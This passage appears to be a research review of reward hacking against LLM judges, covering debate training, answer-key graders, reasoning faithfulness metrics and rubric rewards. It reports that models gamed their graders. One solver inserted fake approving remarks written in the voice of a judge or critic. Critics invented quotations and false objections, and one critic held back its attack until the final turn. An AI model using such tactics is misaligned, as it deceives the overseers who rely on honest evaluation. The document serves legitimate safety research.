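Wen et al. and Liu et al. found that models can learn to exploit a grader in ways that work on new questions and even on other evaluators. Yue and Vance, by contrast, found that accepted wrong answers barely spread. The type of response probably explains most of the difference. A model can add invented evidence or a false policy to almost any long response, but an answer of a few words has no room for either.

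Yue and Vance's own data support this explanation. They compared the effect of several grading errors on new questions with the effect on training questions:

| Grading error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepting wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 67% |
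| Rejecting correct answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

A grader's error carries over to the model when it depends on something the model can recognise in a new question or reproduce in a new answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect graders, similarly distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise exact arithmetic checker. Depending on the error, training slowed down, plateaued too early or collapsed.

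Written solutions give a model more to reproduce. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on GSM8K with judges that saw the whole solution but no answer key. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of solutions to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In a typical accepted error, the model wrote clear, correct steps but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. With a larger judge from the same family (7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion), acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy did not fall.

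The option to abstain also affects which of the grader's mistakes a model can pick up. Yue and Vance's models could abstain on a category the judge scored low and still get half a point. Wen and colleagues' model had to choose one of two answers, so it could not have learned to avoid a category by refusing. Liu and colleagues' models did learn to refuse, but because the judge gave the refusals top marks.

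Training settings may matter too. Yue and Vance trained for 120 steps with a penalty that kept each model close to its original version. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, usually without such a penalty, and the gold judge's scores for models trained on reasoning judges rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. False acceptances can spread without long training, since most of Wang's models learned to exploit their judges within 50 steps. But Wang also used no penalty, so the penalty's role is harder to rule out. When Yue and Vance removed the penalty for a smaller model whose judge accepted free-form replies, the model in one run ended up answering 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence.

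A direct test would repeat the trivia experiment with a written explanation for every answer. As a step towards studying open-ended responses, Yue and Vance collected answers to 1,200 harmless requests. The judges' rejections did not cluster in any category, so there was no shared doubt for a model to learn, and Yue and Vance did not train one.

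## Adding a trained critic: Google DeepMind's debate experiment

In the training experiments described so far, the judge saw only the response it was grading. In debate, a second model argues against the response before the judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on work that the judge can't fully check. The hope is that a judge that would miss an error in a long solution can still confirm it once a critic points it out.

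### Earlier tests of debate

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. They used nine sets of two-choice questions and did not train any of the models. When they randomly assigned the consultant to argue for the right or the wrong answer, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Debate compared less favorably with having the judge answer the question alone. It improved accuracy when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, but otherwise the gain was small or absent. Extra rounds made no significant difference.

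Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway. The judge was then about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. Similarly, JUPE's judges became more lenient toward both right and wrong answers when they saw a rationale. With an opponent present, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

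Arnesen, Rein and Michael later trained models to win debates about reading passages. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they report that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, with no such gain from training consultants. But they assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

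### How the DeepMind training works

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen throughout. They compared four arrangements:

- **Solver alone:** the model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
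- **Solver and critic:** the critic reads the solution and writes a short critique, and the judge reads both.
- **Solver, critic and rebuttal:** the solver also replies to the critique before the judge decides.
- **RLVR:** an answer key replaces the judge, which gives an approximate upper limit for the other three.

The judge solves 66.7% of the validation problems when it answers them itself. The trained model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. The judge would commit to a wrong answer on a third of the problems, so commit-first grading would give no firm guarantee here, and any extra ability has to come from the critic.

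A single model plays both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role, and is trained on both roles at once. It can reason privately before it writes, but the judge sees only what it writes. The judge is instructed to ignore persuasive language and decide only whether the solver's original final answer is correct.

For each solution, the judge votes eight times. If r is the share of votes that accept the answer, the rewards are:

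solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of eight votes accept the solver's answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for bad formatting or an overlong critique. The critic therefore gains from every vote to reject, even when the answer is right.

After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first response from the debate. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. On this view, it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

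### Measuring how well the judge tells right from wrong

The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. The MCC is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key. Let TP be the number of correct answers accepted, TN the wrong answers rejected, FP the wrong answers accepted and FN the correct answers rejected:

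MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A value of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Take an invented set of 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct:

| | Early judge | Exploited judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.95 |
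| Accuracy of the verdicts | 84% | 71% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.15 |

An accuracy of 71% is only one point higher than a judge would score by accepting every answer. The loss is much easier to see in the MCC. Unlike d′, the MCC also changes with the judge's leniency and the mix of right and wrong answers, so a fall in MCC does not show whether the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or one of these other factors changed.

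### What the solver learned without a critic

With the solver alone, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's accuracy rose at first, peaked and then declined.

The solver had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic, approving its own work. It did this in about 90% of responses when training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. The solver also relied on unproved shortcuts, used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

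One accepted error was in a solution to a problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine numbered letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

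The response then included approving remarks attributed to a critic and a judge, and called the result an "Easy win". This run had no critic. The real judge repeated the solver's assumption about letter 9 and accepted 128.

### Results with a critic

When the model also trained as a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The table gives the peak accuracy on the validation problems.

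| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, solver alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, solver and critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic raised the peak by about 2 points. To put this in proportion, the researchers divide it by the whole gap between the solver alone and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

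This percentage is less certain than it looks, because both differences are small. If the true peak with a critic were at the lower end of its interval, the share recovered would be 23%. The upper reference also comes from a single run. The researchers acknowledge that their intervals are too narrow, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

How the researchers chose the peaks may also help debate slightly. They picked each run's best stretch of training by validation accuracy, then reported the accuracy over that same stretch. This raises every method's reported accuracy a little, but a run that stays near its peak for longer has more chances of an unusually good stretch.

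The lasting plateau matters more than the 2 points. The researchers could watch accuracy fall because they had an answer key. A developer without one would see only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, and would not know when to stop training. With a critic, stopping too late reduces accuracy much less.

Slower training could have delayed reward hacking in the debate run even if the critic contributed nothing. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep it stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. However, when they paired solvers and critics from nearby points in training, they found little consistent improvement in either role after about 40% of the run, which suggests that the debate had levelled off and was not just behind in training. A solver-only run at the lower learning rate would test this more directly.

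When the solver trained on only a fifth of the problems and was graded against an answer key, its rewards became much higher on training problems than on validation problems. The gap grew much less when a judge graded the solver without a critic. Learning to convince the judge therefore seems to transfer to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does, which may help explain why judges are so easy to exploit. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that a grader's errors spread when a model can reproduce their cause in any answer.

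### What the critic contributed

The critic's best work closely matches what the theory predicts. On one minimisation problem, the solver correctly found a lower bound on a quantity but assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root at that value. The judge confirmed this through a long calculation and rejected the answer.

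Other critiques alleged errors that did not exist. When the solver correctly found both values of x that make three logarithms form a geometric sequence, the critic claimed that the solution handled a special case inconsistently. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the answer.

Late in training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even though its usual prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm sound work. A more adversarial prompt led to the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the instruction. Solvers told to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake also learned to ignore their prompt, starting with low accuracy but reaching roughly the usual peak accuracy for their setup. This is a fairly mild test, since a model that had acquired a hidden goal in earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

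### A weaker judge

To test the effect of a weaker judge, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge faster than the stronger one. Adding a critic kept the judge's MCC higher and made the solver more accurate, and adding a rebuttal as well improved both further. With the rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as in the ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The rebuttal had made no difference with the stronger judge, probably because there was less to improve.

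The arguments got worse. The critic's arguments included invented quotations, false accusations that the solver had misread the problem, and claims in bold or capital letters. The solver's rebuttals used similar emphasis and made accusations against the critic. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had the rebuttal. In one example, the critic prompted the judge to examine a derivative but identified no error in it, and the solver's short reply explained why the calculation was right.

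### Changes that did not help

The researchers also tried two ways to help the judge without adding a critic. In the first, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the one it considered better. That solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. In a preliminary run, the solver exploited the judge faster than it had with single solutions, although the researchers had hoped that a correct solution would expose the faults of a wrong one.

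A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the solver is right 70% of the time and its two attempts are independent. Both attempts are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%, so correctness cannot decide the winner in 58% of pairs. The real share is probably higher, since attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In these pairs, the judge has to reward something other than correctness, and when both answers are wrong, one of them still gets full marks.

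The second change required the solver to present its work in short numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. The researchers suspect that the format took up effort the model needed for the mathematics, but they did not study these responses closely.

Debate worked no better than training the solver alone when it allowed draws or used a critic that did not learn. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

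### When the critic exploits the judge

The method's most serious problem is that the critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. The team thinks a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

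Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The solver's accuracy still held up. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and a developer without an answer key would find it hard to know whether a limit was tight enough.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a similar way. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, so the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

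The DeepMind team attributes part of the difference to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to leave room for improvement. The lack of a tight word limit on critiques may matter as much.

Their solver could improve despite the wrongful rejections because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between attempts. If correct solutions earn an average of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.1, training still favors correct solutions. If the critic wins every time, both earn 0 and the solver learns nothing about mathematics. Training can therefore tolerate some invented objections, but it is hard to tell how many without an answer key.

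Training a critic to be both honest and persuasive was also difficult. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for classifying fixed solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may change its verdict too rarely or too erratically to give a useful training signal. Either way, the judge's verdicts don't fully reflect the critic's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

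The judge's instructions add to this difficulty by requiring a verdict on the final answer. When a critic finds a real flaw, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is correct. That can mean solving the problem from scratch, which is much harder than confirming a flaw. The accuracy figures also count only final answers, so the solver may have reached some correct ones by unsound reasoning.

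### When a critic improves the verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at what makes a critique useful, without training any models. They let a critic agree or disagree with the solver, and compared the judge's verdicts with those it gave when only the solver argued. The tasks were visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and programming problems with hidden tests.

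They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for identifying correct and wrong answers. The table's last column shows how often the judge checked the work for itself when its verdict was right, first without a critic and then with one.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic | Judge checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
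| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | −1.6 to +1.4, depending on the prompt | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's false-acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points and its false-rejection rate hardly changed. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less once they had a critique, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it.

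There were only five pairings, and both conditions held or both failed in each, so we can't tell which matters more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe the pattern more simply, as a minimum level of capability in the judge. This doesn't necessarily conflict with DeepMind's finding that a weaker judge gains more from extra rounds, because DeepMind weakened its judge by cutting off its reasoning rather than by using a model that can't follow the argument at all.

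Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, since the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a single verdict on a finished answer.

### Does the critic need training?

The DeepMind team's claim that the critic must learn alongside the solver is open to more doubt. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), researchers at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a low-compute substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 hard questions in programming, logic and formal mathematics, and 50 critiques of each solution. This let the researchers vary how strongly they selected the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge.

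On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made no significant difference in any of the three subjects. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and logic but hurt on formal mathematics.

Both findings could be right. In best-of-N selection, the solver doesn't learn from one question to the next, so it can't discover a trick that defeats the same critic every time. Over a long training run, the solver might find one, and then a critic that keeps learning would have an advantage. The researchers at Arcadia Alignment also note that their selection may have been too weak to show this advantage. DeepMind's runs with a fixed critic were only preliminary.

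*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes keeping the critic from exploiting the judge as an open challenge and proposes using several judges. C. Zhou's panel of three judges still accepted most wrong answers after self-play, though it had no critic to point out the errors. That result doesn't show whether a panel would resist a misleading critic, since the critic wins by getting correct answers rejected. If the panel accepts an answer only when every judge does, the critic would need to mislead just one judge.

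## Grading the final answer against an answer key

In debate, a judge decides which side wins, and either side can mislead the judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the upper reference in the debate experiment, avoids this problem by comparing only the final answer with an answer key. The self-play tests with a hidden answer key do the same.

### Matching by rule

*Checking the Checkers* describes how a rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the key. The test may compare text, allow a small numerical tolerance or use algebra software. If the key for 16/64 is "1/4", a checker that compares text will reject "0.25", while one that compares values will accept it.

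These checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested several on four sets of mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Two widely used checkers accepted essentially no wrong answers. One rejected 8% to 22% of the correct answers, depending on the dataset, and the other 5% to 14%.

Graders can reject correct answers because of trivial differences, such as punctuation or a missing box around the answer, or because the answer has several valid forms. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples in which algebra software fails to match disjoint ranges, or a family of functions written with different letters.

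The problem is worse outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two graders on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker agreed on only 22.2% of them, while a model trained to compare answers with keys agreed on 78.7%. Mismatches were most common with lists and free text, but they also occurred on multiple-choice questions when a response described the option instead of giving its letter.

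### A judge that sees the key

An LLM judge can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used one to train models to recall facts. The models answered with a single name or phrase and no reasoning, and Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with the key. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Training reward | Llama 3.1-8B | OLMo 2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
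|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Exact match with the key | 32.1% | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| Judge with the key | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

Exact matching prevented most of the possible improvement because it gave no reward to correct answers with unexpected wording. When correct answers are already rare, false rejections can therefore limit how much a model improves as well as slow its training.

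To check for reward hacking, the researchers had people grade 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. The people rejected 44 answers from before training and 36 from after. Six automated judges then graded the same answers using the answer key, and none accepted an answer that the people had rejected. However, each judge rejected between 4 and 17 correct answers at each stage. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected the fewest and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most.

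With only 36 wrong answers from trained models, a grader that accepts up to about 8% of such answers could still make no errors by chance. Even an 8% rate would be far below that of JUPE's judges, which had no answer key.

The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, recognised correct answers more often after training, crediting 59 of 64 compared with 45 of 56 before. If those rates hold for all the answers, roughly a fifth of the measured improvement for Llama and Qwen on Natural Questions came from wording that was easier to match to the answer key, and the rest was real. This is only a rough estimate because the samples are small.

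The judges in this test also had no rationale to read, and a long response gives a judge more ways to make a mistake, even with the key. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested a grader on responses that worked through a problem, sometimes mentioning the correct answer, but never gave a final one. When the grader could see all the target values, it credited 15.7% of these responses. The researchers suspect that it copied the answer from the key instead of extracting it from the response. Their standard design lowered the error rate by limiting what the grader sees and having a program make the comparison. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that some key-based judges accepted responses with no content at all, though retraining on examples of such responses greatly reduced the problem.

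### When the judge disagrees with the key

A judge with a key may still rely on its own beliefs. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct keys with wrong ones. They used about 3,450 questions from four factual datasets. Each question had two keys, the original and a swapped one, and two answers at least a sentence long, one matching each key. A judge that follows the key should accept the matching answer and reject the other, whichever key it receives.

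One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original key was Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaced it with a name from elsewhere in the dataset, Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, Jens Lehmann.

The table shows error rates, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, for seven of the 13 judges on Natural Questions with random swaps. Each cell gives the rate with the original key, then the rate with the swapped key.

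| Judge | Rejected answers that match the key | Accepted answers that contradict the key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5% → 73.2% | 1.5% → 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3% → 49.7% | 2.2% → 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.6% → 45.7% | 4.3% → 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3% → 25.1% | 11.9% → 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.1% → 49.4% | 1.9% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 0.6% → 1.8% | 1.9% → 16.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% → 1.3% | 2.9% → 7.4% |

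When the answer key was false and contradicted GPT-4o's own knowledge, GPT-4o usually marked the answer that matched the key as wrong. It usually marked the true answer wrong as well, so it did not simply ignore the key. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B almost always accepted the matching answer but sometimes accepted the true one too.

Lee and colleagues attribute these errors to the judges' own knowledge, and several comparisons support this explanation. When the swapped key was the answer the judge would have given, accuracy hardly changed. Swapping in a famous person's name caused more errors than an obscure person's name. Accuracy also fell most on questions about settled facts, especially school science, and least on questions about facts that change quickly.

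Larger models were not consistently better. On Natural Questions with random swaps, Qwen2.5-7B lost 24 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-32B lost 30. But GPT-5, the newest judge in the test, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so the problem may be much smaller in current models.

The researchers tried several prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost when the key was swapped.

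| Prompt | Natural Questions, random | Natural Questions, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the key, not your own knowledge | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Examples with swapped keys | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason before the verdict | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason several times and take a vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

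Explicitly telling the judge to rely on the key helped most with random swaps, but much of the loss remained. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps but usually hurt with random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had overridden the key with its own knowledge. In one case, the key gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the correct answer should be Shere Khan and rejected an answer that matched the key.

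A person might object to that key too. Real mistakes in answer keys are probably more like the plausible swaps, which hurt grading less. Llama 3.3-70B lost 3.5 points on Natural Questions with plausible swaps and 33.4 with random ones.

Overriding a wrong key may produce a more accurate verdict, but the score then depends on the judge's beliefs, which the key was supposed to prevent. The judge could instead grade by the key and report suspected errors separately. A developer could also show the judge only the key and the extracted answer, without the question, which would give it less basis for disputing the key. Lee and colleagues did not test either approach.

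### What happens to the reasoning

Even with a correct key and a perfect comparison, the grader scores only the final answer. The model can write anything before it, including reasoning that it doesn't use or that nobody can follow. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how RLVR affects both problems.

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once and record the probability p(k) that it gives its original answer. They compare this with p(T), the probability after all T tokens, and average the difference over every cut-off point:

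CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T)), for k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its answer after its full reasoning. If the probability was already 95% after the first few words, CIR is close to 0, because the rest of the reasoning made no difference. If it stayed near 5% until late in the reasoning, CIR is much higher.

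Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader can get from the reasoning to an answer. The researchers delete any statement of the answer from the reasoning, then ask GPT-4o-mini for the answer it leads to, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer also scores 1.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including puzzles, algorithms and mathematics. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning the model's answer was largely determined before it wrote any reasoning. On a task that required a series of changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. A Llama model trained on a logic puzzle ended up writing its prompt's placeholder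 text, "reasoning process here".

The likely explanation is that the models didn't need the reasoning on these tasks. The researchers also trained models to answer without reasoning first. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average. Where at least one of the measures had ended high, the models that reasoned did better by 18 points.

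RLVR can also improve the reasoning when a task requires it. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the 40 tasks, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. RLVR therefore doesn't always make the reasoning less useful, but an answer-only reward does nothing to prevent this.

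Yu and colleagues tried two repairs. For one, they took eight tasks on which both CIR and SR had fallen to nearly zero and trained the model to imitate o3-mini's explanations, without the final answers, before applying RLVR. With 64 explanations, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of explanations. Some of that gain may come from methods the model learned from o3-mini rather than from clearer reasoning.

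The other repair needs no examples. It adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = correctness + weight × (CIR or SR)

Training on either measure generally raised both, while final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. A model could raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also rescored the reasoning with paraphrases of the question removed, and SR still improved. The added reward did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero, because the reward contains no information about how to solve them.

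### Credit for individual steps

Neither CIR nor SR checks whether the steps are correct. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, combine an answer key with a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem. They first had an LLM judge check 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B step by step. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of those solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. An answer-only reward treats every step in a solution alike, so it reinforces wrong steps when the answer is correct and discourages correct steps when the answer is wrong.

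To write the rubrics, GPT-5 solved each problem several times. The researchers used the answer key to sort its solutions into correct and flawed ones, and GPT-5 then compared the two groups to produce a short list of rubric items. Each item describes a necessary step, a common mistake or an optional insight.

In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). The rubric has three necessary steps: multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtract 2 to get 10. It also lists leaving out the 2 as a mistake.

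During training, the model writes its solution in numbered steps. A judge, gpt-oss-20b, identifies which rubric items apply and links each to a step. The necessary steps share a total of 0.8 points, the mistakes share −1 and the insights share 1. A solution that multiplies the equations correctly in step 1 gets 0.8/3, or about 0.27, for that step. If it then leaves out the 2 in step 2, that step gets −1.

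The method compares each step's points with those for the same-numbered step in other attempts at the problem, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It treats the reward for the final answer in the same way, then adds the two:

training signal for a step = answer score relative to other attempts + step score relative to other attempts

Without the comparison between attempts, the model put its whole solution into a single step that earned all the rubric points, and average accuracy fell from 72.5% with the full method to 56.8%.

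Rubric scores were clearly related to correctness. In 100 solutions from training, those with correct answers satisfied 74.2% of the necessary-step items and triggered 2.5% of the listed mistakes, while those with wrong answers satisfied 24.7% and triggered 24.2%. The correlation between correctness and the share of necessary-step items satisfied was 0.62. Part of this correlation is by construction, because some necessary-step items state the correct final value, as the third item in the example does. The judge agreed with people on 89% of the item verdicts and 81% of the step choices.

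The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The answer-only method is DAPO, a form of RLVR.

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Answer only | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric, one score for the whole response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Answer plus rubric credit for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Step-by-step credit also helped when the researchers used other judges. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B as judge, the 8-billion-parameter model still reached 71.0%. The gains on programming were smaller, and on one of four benchmarks the answer-only method still scored slightly higher.

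The reasoning also seems to have improved. With step-level credit, 14 of the model's 30 solutions on the 2025 AIME had a correct answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 when the rubric gave one score per response. That difference is too small to be reliable on its own. The share of responses that kept repeating or revising themselves was 56.8% for the untrained model, 48.1% with the response-level rubric and 26.5% with step-level credit. The response-level rubric therefore did not create the problem as Xie and colleagues measured it, though they attribute its higher rate to models inflating their rubric scores. It did increase explicit self-correction, from an average of 0.9 phrases per response to 25.4, compared with 14.8 with step-level credit.

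### Adding or multiplying the two scores

A developer who grades both the answer and the rationale has to decide how to combine the scores. Let a be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be the rationale's score from 0 to 1. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses a weighted sum, in which λ is the weight on the reasoning:

sum = λs + (1 − λ)a

A second option is the product, a × s. A third gives correct answers the weighted sum and wrong answers zero. The table compares all three for invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

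| Response | a | s | Sum | Product | Sum for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good rationale | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Correct, poor rationale | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, convincing rationale | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, poor rationale | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

A convincing rationale raises the score of a wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.45 under the sum, but the score stays at 0 under the product. The difference matters most on hard questions, where every attempt may be wrong. The sum then trains the model toward whichever wrong answer has the best-scoring rationale, while the product scores every attempt 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

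A large weight on the rationale can put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one. With λ = 0.9, one of the settings in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, the wrong answer with a convincing rationale gets 0.81 and the correct answer with a poor one gets 0.37. This can't happen when λ is 0.5 or less, because correctness then counts for at least as much as the largest possible difference between rationales, though the two answers can tie at 0.5. A tie is also possible when Yu and colleagues add SR with a weight of 1, since a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning and a correct answer with insufficient reasoning both earn 1. Accuracy did not fall in their experiments, but they trained small models for a limited time.

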